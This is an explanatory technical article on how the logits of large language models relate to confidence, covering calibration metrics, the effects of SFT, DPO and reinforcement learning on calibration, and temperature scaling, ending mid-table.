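# Making the logits of large language models reflect confidence: rescaling, fine-tuning losses and decoding

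## Logits, confidence and how the match between them is measured

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. People treat the probability a model gives its answer as its confidence. If that probability matches how often such answers are right, a user can act on answers at 95% and check those at 60%. After pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, its next-token probabilities generally match how often the token is right. Post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions and suit human preferences, worsens this match, as *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) notes in reviewing earlier work. Confidence then tends to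 fall in a narrow range, usually close to certainty, whether the answer is right or wrong. Researchers have proposed remedies at every stage from the training loss to token sampling. Judging them requires some arithmetic about logits and a way to measure whether confidence follows correctness.

### From a context to a probability

The network first converts the text so far, the context, into a list of d numbers, the hidden state h. Its output layer is a matrix W with one row for each of the V tokens in the vocabulary, and the product z = Wh gives V logits. Softmax exponentiates each logit and divides by the total:

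pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Adding the same constant c to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies each exponential and their sum by exp(c), and the factor cancels. With two options, the formula for the probability of one reduces to 1 / (1 + exp(−gap)), where the gap is that option's logit minus the other's. A gap of 4 gives 98.2% whether the logits are 12 and 8 or 112 and 108.

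Two sets of logits yield the same probabilities only if they differ by a single constant in each context. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) proves this using the fact that the ratio of two probabilities is the exponential of the gap between their logits. Subtracting the same constant from every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so practical softmax code subtracts the largest logit before exponentiating, according to *Numerical stability analysis of large language models* (2025). This keeps every exponential at or below one.

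Kadav, Flores and colleagues (2026), in *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization*, checked this property on the output layers of seven models. They subtracted the same vector from every row of W, which shifts all the logits in a context by the same amount. For ordinary output layers, the KL divergence between the old and new predictions, which is zero when two distributions are identical, was about 10⁻⁹ or less. Google's Gemma 4 needed a correction because it passes each logit through a tanh curve to keep it within bounds, so a equal shift before the curve becomes unequal after it. Rounding the weights to save memory also breaks the equivalence. When the output layer of Microsoft's Phi-4-mini was rounded to 4 bits, a well-chosen shift reduced the divergence from the original model to 0.351, compared with 1.23 without it.

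### Two forms of concentration

Concentration means that confidence values, or the logit gaps behind them, fall in a narrow band no matter how hard the question is. It takes two forms, which need opposite corrections.

Saturation means that nearly all top probabilities lie close to 1. Softmax saturates easily. With two options, doubling the logit gap from 5 to 10 raises the top probability only from 99.3% to 99.995%. The logit gaps may still differ between easy and hard questions even when the probabilities are almost the same.

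In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) give an idea of how common saturation is among tokens. They collected over a million tokens of reasoning from Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on problems from the AIME mathematics competition, and computed the entropy of each prediction, which measures how widely the probability is spread. The entropy was below 0.01 for 50.64% of the tokens, which implies a top probability above 99.8%, and above 0.672 for only 20%. Much of this certainty is probably warranted, since the low-entropy tokens were often word endings, bits of code or parts of formulas that the context almost fully determines. Saturation becomes a fault when the answer tokens are saturated too, regardless of whether the answer is right.

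Entropy is easier to picture as a number of choices. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) defines the branching factor as the exponential of the average entropy per token. A branching factor of 12 represents the same uncertainty as choosing among 12 equally likely tokens. At the start of an output, it can drop from 12 in a base model (one without post-training) to 1.2 in its post-trained counterpart.

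The other form is compression, in which the logits cannot spread far enough to express differences. If the widest gap a model can produce between two options is 1, its confidence stays between 50% and 73%, however obvious the answer. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (Huang, Lu and Zeng, 2025) derives a limit of this kind for the output layer. If no entry of the hidden state is larger than σₕ and the output matrix stretches a vector by at most a factor σ_C, the length of the logit vector is at most ρ√d, where ρ = σₕσ_C and d is the number of entries in the hidden state. This limits the gap between one logit and all its rivals, and for a large vocabulary the widest possible gap is also very nearly ρ√d.

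The logit gap needed for a given confidence grows with the number of rival tokens. A gap of 4.6 gives 99% confidence against a single rival, but 99,999 rivals with equal logits require a gap of 16.1. A model with a small hidden state and a large vocabulary therefore has a minimum entropy, and Huang and colleagues argue that such models have trouble becoming overconfident. However, that minimum depends on ρ, which training can raise by enlarging the weights. The theorem therefore makes sharp predictions harder for a small model but doesn't rule them out, and only measurement can show whether a particular model suffers from compression.

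### Calibration and its error

Calibration is agreement between confidence and the frequency of being right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, a study of image and document classifiers from before the era of chat models, write the ideal as

P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

If a model is calibrated, eighty of every hundred answers it gives with confidence 0.8 should be right. No finite sample can confirm this at every confidence level, so researchers sort answers into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers. A reliability diagram plots the share of right answers against the average confidence. The points fall on the diagonal if the model is calibrated and below it if the model is overconfident. The diagram does not show how many answers each bin holds,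 so a large dip may come from only a few answers.

Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average distance from the diagonal weighted by the size of the bins:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose a model gives ten answers and six are right. It gives four answers with 95% confidence and gets three right, four with 70% confidence and gets two right, and two with 40% confidence and gets one right. The distances between confidence and accuracy in the three groups are 0.20, 0.20 and 0.10, so the ECE is 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.18, or 18 percentage points. Real models can do considerably worse. In *SupportCal*, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured 20.6 points for the post-trained Qwen2.5-32B and 50.4 for Gemma3-4B on MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance exam questions, before any correction.

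ECE uses absolute distances, so it does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. The two answers at 40% were underconfident and the other eight overconfident, and all ten add to the total. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) therefore also reports an overconfidence gap, which is the average confidence minus the accuracy. For the ten answers, it is 0.74 − 0.60 = 0.14. The paper's experiments use confidence that a model writes out as a number rather than softmax probability, but the gap is calculated the same way. On science questions, Qwen3-8B stated an average confidence of 0.897 and was right 31% of the time, a gap of 58.7 points. After one version of the paper's training remedy, the average confidence fell to 0.382 and the gap to −11.8 points, so the model was now underconfident.

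Figures from different papers are also not strictly comparable. Luo and colleagues use ten bins of equal width, while others use bins that each hold the same number of answers, or use smoothing instead of bins.

### Discrimination

A model's confidence can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless for telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and assigns 60% confidence to every answer, whether the question is trivial or far too hard for it. All the answers then fall in one bin, where confidence equals accuracy, so the ECE is zero.

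This model lacks discrimination, the separation of right answers from wrong ones by confidence. Discrimination is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance level. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024) describe the reverse of the 60% model in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*. A model with confidence 0.9 on every right answer and 0.8 on every wrong one is badly calibrated but has an AUROC of 1.

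They found something similar in 14 chat models that are now several generations old. Confidence was mostly too high, but AUROC ranged from 51.8% for Falcon 7B to 85.5% for GPT-4 Turbo. AUROC rose with accuracy on the questions (correlation 0.83), whereas calibration error showed no significant relation to accuracy.

Two other scores depend on both calibration and discrimination. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Log loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome. Researchers usually apply it to the probability of the correct label, which makes it the same as the cross-entropy used in training, but the table below applies it to the simpler question of whether the answer was right. Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that their expected value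 is lowest when the stated probability is the true one. They differ most on confident mistakes. A wrong answer given with 99.9% confidence scores almost 1 under the Brier score, close to the maximum, and 6.9 under log loss, which has no upper limit.

| Confidence on the ten answers | ECE | Brier score | Log loss | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As first given (95%, 70%, 40%) | 0.18 | 0.259 | 0.770 | 0.625 |
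| Always 60% | 0 | 0.240 | 0.673 | 0.5 |
| Each group reset to its own accuracy (75%, 50%, 50%) | 0 | 0.225 | 0.641 | 0.625 |

Assigning 60% confidence to every answer beats the original confidences on three of the four measures, even though it gives no information about which answers are correct, and only AUROC reflects this. The last row keeps the original separation between correct and incorrect answers, corrects the calibration, and has the best Brier score and log loss of the three.

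The same thing happens with real data. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports on 554 placements that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 made in a collaborative task, of which 296 (53.4%) were right. Confidence from the token probabilities averaged 0.973. Rescaling with a single fitted number, the temperature, lowered the average to 0.531 and cut the ECE from 0.442 to 0.157 and the Brier score from 0.439 to 0.271. AUROC went from 0.644 to 0.623, a change within sampling error, so confidence had moved closer to the average but separated right placements from wrong ones no better than before. The rescaled Brier score was still worse than the 0.249 that would have come from always forecasting the overall accuracy.

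A low ECE is easy to achieve once there are labelled answers to fit. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), which studies models that interpret the internal activations of other models, found that fitting a calibrator to half of the data gave nearly every confidence measure a low ECE, including measures that had been higher for wrong answers than for right ones. Rescaling a score cannot change the order of the answers, so the methods then differ in AUROC. (Temperature is a slight exception when there are three or more options, because confidence then depends on several gaps between logits and the order of a few questions can change.) Training methods can also rank differently on the two measures. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the method of *CALIBER* (2026) had the higher AUROC and a rival, DCPO-lite, had the lower ECE.

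### Confidence in what?

"The model's confidence" can refer to its confidence in a token, an answer option or a meaning, and these three values may differ considerably for the same question.

Next-token confidence is the top softmax probability over the vocabulary. In multiple-choice questions, one token can stand for the whole answer, so Plaut and colleagues searched each response for the answer letter and recorded its probability. Luo and colleagues instead apply softmax only to the logits of the answer options, which preserves the gaps between those logits and ignores all other tokens. If A has a probability of 0.30, B has 0.10 and the remaining 0.60 is spread over tokens that aren't answer options, the next-token confidence in A is 30% and the option confidence is 75%.

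Confidence is harder to measure for free-form answers because the same answer can be worded in many ways. A model asked for the capital of France may produce "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence, so the probability of any one string is a poor measure of its confidence in Paris. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sample 50 responses to each question at temperature 1 and group those with the same meaning, using text matching or a second language model. They define semantic confidence as the share of responses in the largest group, and count the model as correct if that group's answer is correct. By this measure, base models that answered directly were well calibrated, but post-trained models often were not.

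Whether a model appears overconfident or underconfident depends partly on how confidence is defined. Base models that reasoned step by step on school mathematics problems appeared underconfident because their most common final answer was almost always right but often had only a weak plurality over scattered alternatives. A single sampled answer would have been right less often. Token probabilities within a response cannot replace agreement between sampled answers as a measure of confidence, because a model may be nearly certain of each digit once its reasoning has settled on a result, yet reach a different result on the next attempt.

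### Where one can intervene

Developers can change the training loss, and with it the gaps between logits that the model learns to produce. They can alter the output layer so that logits stay within bounds. They can also keep the model unchanged and transform its logits, which requires access to those logits and some data for choosing the transformation. At decoding, they can change how the next token is drawn from the probabilities or choose which of the many logits in a response to read as confidence.

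## Why training pushes confidence towards certainty

Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce example responses, normally use the same loss, cross-entropy. If y is the target, the token that actually comes next in the training text, the loss in terms of logits is

L = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The derivative of the last term with respect to a logit zᵢ is the softmax probability pᵢ, and the first term contributes −1 only when i is the target. Hence

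∂L/∂zᵢ = pᵢ − tᵢ

where tᵢ is 1 for the target token and 0 for every other token. Each training step moves the logits against this gradient. It raises the target's logit in proportion to 1 − p_y, the probability the target still lacks, and lowers each rival's logit in proportion to that rival's probability.

With a target of exactly 1, the gradient disappears only when p_y is 1, and no finite logit gap gives a probability of 1. With two options, the loss is log(1 + exp(−gap)), which always falls as the gap widens, from 0.0067 at a gap of 5 to 0.000045 at a gap of 10. The gradient also shrinks quickly, so if gradient descent could adjust the two logits directly, the gap would grow roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, and ten times as much training would add about 2.3. But a network's logits share weights, and enlarging those weights is one easy way to widen the gaps on all training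 examples at once. This also widens the gaps on other questions, including those where the top answer is wrong.

### Varied text and repeated examples

Certainty no longer minimises the loss when similar contexts continue in different ways. Suppose a model cannot tell 100 contexts apart, and 70 of them continue with token A and 30 with token B. If the model gives A a probability of p_A, the average gradient on A's logit is p_A − 0.7, which is zero when p_A is 0.7. If p_A rises to 0.9, the 70 contexts push the logit up with a gradient of 0.1 each, 7 in total, while the other 30 push it down with 0.9 each, 27 in total, so training lowers p_A again. A model cannot memorise every continuation in a large and varied body of text, so it lowers its loss mainly by learning such frequencies, which also hold for new text.

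A fine-tuning set may hold only a few thousand examples, and developers often train on it several times. A model with billions of parameters can then learn to recognise each of the 100 contexts individually. The 70 and the 30 no longer conflict, because each example has its own target of exactly 1, and the training loss is lowest when the model is certain on all of them. On new contexts of the same kind, the model may still be right only 70% of the time, but its logit gaps are far wider than the 0.85 that 70% confidence requires. The training loss keeps falling while the loss on held-out examples rises.

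Nakkiran and colleagues use this difference to explain why the base language models they tested were all well calibrated when answering directly, whereas image classifiers vary from well calibrated to severely overconfident. Developers of language models watch the held-out loss and stop training before it rises, but developers of classifiers care about the error rate and often keep training while the held-out loss climbs. Nakkiran and colleagues base this explanation on training practice rather than on their experiments.

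### Why base models can be calibrated about meaning

Cross-entropy is computed on tokens, so it is not obvious why minimizing it should make a model's confidence in the meaning of an answer match its accuracy. Nakkiran and colleagues propose an explanation based on reductions in loss that training would probably achieve.

Suppose that on questions where 70% of a model's sampled answers share one meaning, that meaning is right only 60% of the time. We can adjust the model by adding a constant τ to the log-probability of every response with that meaning, then rescaling so that the probabilities still sum to 1. At τ = 0, the slope of the average loss is confidence minus accuracy, 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10, which has the same form as the gradient on a single logit. A slightly negative τ therefore lowers the loss, and the best value, −0.44, reduces it by about 0.023 per question. The paper proves that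 a model is perfectly calibrated about meaning exactly when no such adjustment, with τ depending only on the confidence, can lower its loss.

The rest of the explanation is less well proven, because it assumes that pretraining leaves no easily learned improvement unused. Nakkiran and colleagues can cite proofs only of weaker versions of this claim. They then ask when the adjustment is easy to learn. A language model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" answers less likely it must change the probabilities of the first token, before it has settled on a wording. They show that a small added circuit could do this if it had, at each point in the response, the probability that the response will end up with the most common meaning. The model needs a good estimate of the distribution of its own answers for this, but it does not need the correct answer.

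The theory therefore predicts calibration when a model trained with cross-entropy can estimate that distribution from the question alone. It gives no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning or preference alignment, which use other losses, but does not rule it out. The mechanism also fails with step-by-step reasoning, because on a hard problem the model cannot predict its final answer before working it out, and with question sets unlike the training text. The paper's example of such a set is TruthfulQA, which asks about common human misconceptions.

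More than 650 evaluations, on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, largely supported this. Base models that answered directly were well calibrated, even those with under a billion parameters, and more accurate base models were no better calibrated. On mathematics, the models were no longer well calibrated when they reasoned before answering. In a more direct test, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small add-ons to five Qwen2.5 base models to produce immediately the distribution of final answers that each model would reach on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The add-ons did worst for step-by-step answers and for the smallest model, and calibration was also poor in those cases. This is a correlation over 15 configurations, but it offers a way to predict where calibration will fail without using the correct answers.

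### Preference alignment and reinforcement learning

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses, a preferred one y_w and a rejected one y_l. Let r(y) be the probability of a response under the current model divided by its probability under the starting model. The loss is

L = −log σ(β [log r(y_w) − log r(y_l)])

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) and β is a positive constant. Only the difference between the two logarithms matters. If training divides the probabilities of both responses by ten, the loss stays the same, and the lost probability goes to responses outside the pair. Nothing in the loss compares a probability with how often the answer is right.

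The loss also keeps falling as the difference grows. When the responses are single-letter answers, the difference is the change in the logit gap between them. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) uses a β of 0.05 in its experiments. At that value, the push towards a wider gap still has more than half its initial strength after the gap has grown by 20.

Reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one favours certainty more directly. Suppose that, among questions a model can't tell apart, answer A is right for 60% and answer B for 40%. If the model answers A with probability p, its average reward is 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p. The average reward is 0.52 if the model matches the true frequency (p = 0.6) and 0.60 if it always answers A (p = 1). Cross-entropy on the same questions is lowest at p = 0.6.

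The most common algorithms, PPO and GRPO, clip each update to keep it small. (GRPO samples a group of responses to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average.) Clipping slows training but doesn't change the solution it moves towards. A penalty for departing from the starting model does change that solution, but developers usually make the penalty weak or omit it. With the weight of 0.001 that Xie and colleagues used, the best logit gap for the plain reward in the example above is 200 wider than the starting model's.

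Without a constraint that ties confidence to accuracy, training can leave a model miscalibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues found that a version of Mistral-7B trained with SFT and then DPO was significantly miscalibrated, while the base model and the version trained with SFT alone were better calibrated. Explicit calibration objectives such as CATTO try to add this constraint.

Adding a proper scoring rule to the reward should improve calibration in principle, but good calibration may still be hard to achieve in practice. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes GRPO runs on Qwen3-14B that rewarded both correctness and a good Brier score for the model's written confidence. In the longest run (437 steps), average stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 while accuracy ranged from 0.69 to 0.81. SFT from the same checkpoint reached an in-domain ECE of 3.1 percentage points.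 The paper calls the GRPO runs lightly tuned, so they show only that calibration was not easy to achieve with GRPO.

In on-policy distillation, the student model writes its own responses, and a stronger teacher model supplies a full probability distribution as the target for each token. These targets tie the scale of the student's probabilities to the teacher's confidence rather than to the student's accuracy. According to Zhang and colleagues, the student's stated confidence typically stays near 1 because it picks up the teacher's high confidence.

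### SFT, DPO and GRPO on the same data

Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with SFT, GRPO and DPO on the same seven tasks, using 5,000 examples per task, and tested it on those tasks. They included classifying news articles, solving GSM8K maths problems and answering TriviaQA trivia questions. For classification, the researchers measured option confidence, computed over the valid labels. For open questions, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was correct, and divided the probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No".

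| Qwen3-4B, average over seven tasks | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 78.2% | 0.806 | 16.3 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.879 | 3.4 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 13.5 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 11.7 |

SFT improved discrimination as well as calibration, so it did more than lower confidence uniformly. For example, the researchers sorted the original model's answers on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, into tenths by confidence. The second-lowest tenth had an average confidence of 99.4% but an accuracy of 52%. After SFT, that tenth had an average confidence of 61.4% and an accuracy of 61%.

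Xie and colleagues conclude that GRPO and DPO degrade the reliability of confidence, but their results support this only in part. Both methods lowered ECE, which is an improvement, and only DPO lowered AUROC. Much of the fall in ECE probably came from better accuracy. If a model is almost always near 100% confident, its ECE is close to its error rate, so answering more questions correctly lowers ECE even if confidence does not change. Qwen3 had already gone through GRPO before these experiments, so the experiments show how further reinforcement learning affects a saturated model, not how the saturation arose. Confidence saturated at both ends of the scale. On TriviaQA after GRPO, the middle tenths included answers that the model gave a 1.1% chance of being correct, yet 44% of them were right.

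The paper recommends a short round of SFT after reinforcement learning, using self-distillation, in which the model learns from its own outputs. For GSM8K, the model generated several solutions, and the first with the right final answer was kept. For TriviaQA, it generated answers until one matched a reference. The model was then trained on these responses with ordinary cross-entropy. Self-distillation on GSM8K raised accuracy from 92.5% to 94.6%, whereas training on the solutions supplied with GSM8K lowered it to 83.1%, because their style differed from the model's.

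The training set also contained right and wrong answers labelled for the "Is this correct?" question, so SFT directly trained the probability that the researchers later measured. DPO's task on the open questions was less informative because the rejected response was an empty string.

The recalibrated confidence was useful for deciding when to look up documents. Xie and colleagues let the model do this for TriviaQA questions whenever its confidence fell below a threshold. Moving the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 raised the original model's lookup rate only from 25% to 31%, because so few answers had intermediate confidence. After SFT, the same change raised it from 1.6% to 83.5%. Looking up documents for 58% of questions then achieved 95% of the possible gain in accuracy.

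Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues made a second comparison in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, a study done largely at Amazon. They trained three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, on 500 examples from either CommonsenseQA or OpenAI's content moderation data. They also tested each model on a related set it had not trained on, either OpenBookQA (science questions) or XSTest (safe and unsafe prompts). The table gives ECE in percentage points, averaged over the three models.

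| Test set | Starting model | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (in-domain) | 22.6 | 7.4 | 18.7 |
| OpenBookQA (out-of-domain) | 12.3 | 4.6 | 7.7 |
| OpenAI moderation (in-domain) | 19.3 | 4.2 | 11.3 |
| XSTest (out-of-domain) | 18.9 | 9.0 | 15.3 |

GRPO was about 3 points more accurate than SFT on average, but the models differed in more than their training loss. The SFT models gave their decision immediately, while the GRPO models reasoned first. In both cases, confidence was the probability of the decision token.

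That token carries little information after reasoning. Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 responses per question from the starting models, and between 94.6% and 99.9% of them had a decision probability above 99%. They then replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that led to a different answer. The decision flipped in at least 92% of cases, and the new decision was again almost certain. The token reflects the conclusion of the preceding text, so any doubt has to show up earlier. Reinforcement learning therefore has hardly any moderately confident responses to favour, even if the reward took calibration into account. To test their explanation, the researchers added a cross-entropy term on the decision token. After a wrong answer, its target was an even spread over the options. Average ECE on CommonsenseQA fell to 13.1, which supports the explanation.

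### Confidence before, during and after reasoning

Even if the final token is uninformative after reasoning, earlier tokens may still distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested this on competition mathematics with three descendants of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, all trained on the same problems. The SFT model learned from a larger reasoning model's correct solutions, the GRPO model from right-or-wrong rewards, and the distilled model from the larger model's token probabilities on its own attempts. The study measured confidence by how sharply each next-token distribution peaked, and reported discrimination and accuracy instead of ECE.

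Measured before any reasoning, this score was best at predicting whether a model would solve a problem for the distilled model, with an average AUROC of 0.644, compared with 0.594 for the starting model, 0.526 for the SFT model and 0.320 for the GRPO model. An AUROC well below 0.5 means the GRPO model tended to be more confident on the problems it failed, although the reversed signal still carries information about whether it will succeed.

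Li and colleagues sampled many solutions to each problem and compared a vote among all of them with a vote among the 10% in which the model was most confident. Restricting the vote raised the GRPO model's accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8%, but lowered the SFT model's from 59.8% to 54.4% and the distilled model's from 58.5% to 53.5%. Late in its reasoning, the distilled model became more confident in its wrong solutions than in its right ones.

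The SFT model's confidence was most useful during reasoning. Abandoning solutions when confidence dropped cut token use to 30% and raised the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition from 18.8% to 26.9%. So reinforcement learning can leave the scale of the probabilities wrong and still improve discrimination at some points in a response. The evidence comes from one 7-billion-parameter model family, and the AIME problem sets are small.

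### Does SFT harm calibration or restore it?

Other studies report that tuning a model to follow instructions worsens its calibration. Huang, Lu and Zeng found this by comparing open base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, made the same comparison for Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on three multiple-choice tests. ECE based on answer probabilities rose for every model on every test. On MMLU, which covers academic and professional subjects, it rose from 4.4 to 21.3 points for Qwen, from 1.2 to 22.3 for Mistral and from 0.5 to 5.9 for Llama. Qwen's accuracy on MMLU barely changed, from 71.8% to 71.7%.

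When the researchers sampled five explanations of each answer, the instruct versions' explanations also resembled one another more in all nine pairings, although the wording within them sometimes became more varied. These changes did not consistently track the changes in calibration.

The studies that favour SFT differ from these in several ways that bear on the result.

| Study | Starting model | Training compared | Confidence measure | Effect on ECE |
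|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proskurina and colleagues | Base | Full recipe of the released instruct model | Answer probability | Worse in 9 of 9 |
| Proskurina and colleagues | Base | Full recipe of the released instruct model | Stated number | Better in 6 of 9 |
| Nakkiran and colleagues | Base | SFT alone, and SFT followed by DPO | Agreement between sampled answers | SFT alone better than SFT with DPO |
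| Xie and colleagues | Already trained with GRPO | SFT on the tested tasks | Label or "Yes" probability | 16.3 to 3.4 points |
| Yaldiz and colleagues | Apparently post-trained | SFT on 500 labelled decisions | Decision-token probability | Better on all four test sets |

Much of the conflict comes from differences in how well calibrated the models were before tuning. A base model with an ECE of 0.5 points can hardly improve, while a saturated model has a lot of error to remove. The "instruction tuning" found to be harmful also includes more than SFT. A released instruct model has been through every stage its developer applied, so comparing it with the base model cannot show which stage did the damage. The Mistral family allows SFT and DPO to be compared separately, and DPO appears to do more damage there, though the evidence comes from only one model.

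Cross-entropy can fit the frequency of right answers only on the kinds of question in the training data. Xie and colleagues trained on labels for the same tasks they tested, and Yaldiz and colleagues found that the benefit carried over to related tasks of the same form. Neither result implies that SFT on general conversations would calibrate answers to exam questions.

Whether tuning improves or worsens calibration can depend on how confidence is measured. The base models in Proskurina and colleagues' study often stated confidence that was much too low. Qwen's base version stated an average confidence of 27% on CommonsenseQA but answered 85% of the questions correctly. Tuning raised its stated confidence to 39%, which reduced the calibration error, but also pushed its answer probabilities too high.

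SFT can therefore restore a saturated model's calibration on tasks like those in its training data, and the evidence that SFT by itself ruins a base model's calibration is weaker than comparisons of released models suggest. The effect of repeating examples is harder to judge. Xie and colleagues trained for 1,600 steps of 32 examples, only about one and a half passes over their 35,000 examples, which leaves little opportunity for memorising. Each of these comparisons reports a single length of training, so none tests whether calibration breaks down once the held-out loss begins to rise.

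## Dividing all logits by one fitted temperature

If training has widened a model's logit gaps by the same factor on every question, dividing all its logits by that factor restores the right probabilities. Temperature scaling attempts this with a single positive number T:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A temperature T above 1 narrows every gap between logits and lowers confidence, and a T below 1 does the reverse. As T grows without limit, the probabilities of K options all approach 1/K. As T approaches zero, the top option's probability approaches 1. With two options, temperature scaling takes the T-th root of the odds. At T = 2, odds of 99 to 1 become about 9.95 to 1, so a confidence of 99% falls to 90.9%.

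Temperature scaling works without the logits if a provider discloses the probabilities of all the options. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, show that raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives the same distribution as dividing the logits by T.

### Fitting the temperature

The developer sets aside labelled questions that the model did not train on, runs the model on them and stores the logits. A standard optimiser then finds the T that gives the lowest average log loss on the correct labels. The model's weights do not change, and the same T applies to every later question. Guo and colleagues found T in about ten iterations, which took a fraction of a second.

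Suppose every question has two options and a logit gap of 4, so the model's confidence is always 98.2%, but only 75% of its answers are right. If q is the confidence after scaling, the average log loss is

L = −0.75 log q − 0.25 log(1 − q)

The log loss is lowest at q = 0.75, where the odds are 3 to 1 and the logit gap is ln 3, or about 1.10. The fitted temperature therefore satisfies 4/T = ln 3, so T ≈ 3.64. This lowers the log loss from 1.018 to 0.562.

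With more options or a mixture of gaps, there is usually no such simple formula, but Mattei and Loureiro give a condition that the best temperature meets. The actual log loss must equal the average entropy of the scaled probabilities, which is the loss expected if those probabilities were true. In the example, the expected loss was 0.090 before scaling and the actual loss was 1.018. After scaling, both are 0.562.

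They also prove that the loss is convex in 1/T, so an optimiser cannot get stuck in a local minimum that isn't the global one. The fit fails if every answer in the held-out set is right, because lowering T then always reduces the loss and the procedure pushes confidence to certainty. This can happen by chance when the set is small. A model that is 98% accurate has about a 36% chance of making no mistakes on 50 questions. Mattei and Loureiro suggest forbidding temperatures below 1 or adding mild regularisation.

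Fitting a temperature with log loss can correct overconfidence that the same loss helped to cause in training. This probably works because the temperature is a single number fitted to fresh examples, and it can memorise almost nothing compared with a large network. Mattei and Loureiro caution that overfitting may not be the whole explanation, since theoretical work on simpler models has found that calibration does not worsen steadily as the number of parameters grows.

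A single temperature works less well when gap size predicts accuracy poorly. Suppose half the questions have a gap of 2 and half a gap of 6, but the model is right on 75% of each half. Log loss is lowest at T ≈ 4.4, which gives confidences of 61% and 80%. These average 70%, which is below the accuracy. An alternative, expectation consistency, chooses T so that average confidence equals accuracy. In this example, T ≈ 3.4 gives confidences of 64% and 86%, which average 75% but have a higher ECE (10.6 points instead of 9.2). No temperature can give both halves 75% confidence, because questions with wider gaps always get higher confidence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) identifies the reliance on one global T as the method's main limitation.

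### Why the chosen answer cannot change

If two options have logits z_a > z_b, then z_a/T > z_b/T because T is positive. The exponential function is increasing, so exp(z_a/T) > exp(z_b/T), and softmax divides both by the same sum. Option a therefore has the higher probability at every temperature. This holds for every pair, so the ranking of the options stays the same, including which one is on top.

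Accuracy is therefore the same before and after scaling, and a developer can add, refit or remove the temperature without testing the model's answers again. But a wrong answer that is ranked first also stays first. If a model ranks the wrong option B above the right option A on a two-option question, a high temperature can bring B's probability down towards 50% but never below it. With K options, confidence in the top answer cannot fall below 1/K. If a model gets 40% of two-option questions right, temperature scaling leaves it at least 10 points overconfident on average.

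When confidence is saturated, scaling can make differences between questions visible. At T = 5, for example, gaps of 5 and 10 give confidences of 73.1% and 88.1% instead of two values above 99%. This is useful if answers with the wider gap are right more often. If every question has a gap of 4, scaling gives every answer the same confidence, which leaves discrimination at chance level.

Temperature scaling leaves AUROC unchanged when questions have two options, but with three or more it can change how questions rank by confidence. Suppose the top answer's logit exceeds the other two by 1.2 and 12 on one question, and by 2 and 2 on another. The top answer's confidence is 77% on the first question and 79% on the second. At T = 4, these fall to 56% and 45%, because the second question has two close alternatives and the first has only one. This reordering may raise or lower AUROC, since the fit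 adds no information about which individual answers are right.

### More flexible alternatives

Platt scaling is an older method for two-option problems. It multiplies the gap between the two logits by a number a, adds a shift b, and converts the result to a probability. Temperature scaling is the special case with a = 1/T and b = 0. The shift helps when a model favours "Yes" whatever the question, but it can also change the model's answer. If a = 1 and b = −1, a gap of 0.5 in favour of "Yes" becomes a gap of 0.5 in favour of "No".

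*Calibration of Neural Networks* (2023) writes the related methods as softmax(Wz + b), where z is the vector of logits, W is a matrix and b is a list of shifts. Matrix scaling fits all of W and b, while vector scaling fits only one multiplier and one shift per option.

| Method | Fitted numbers, 4 options | Fitted numbers, 100 options | Can the top answer change? | Risk of overfitting |
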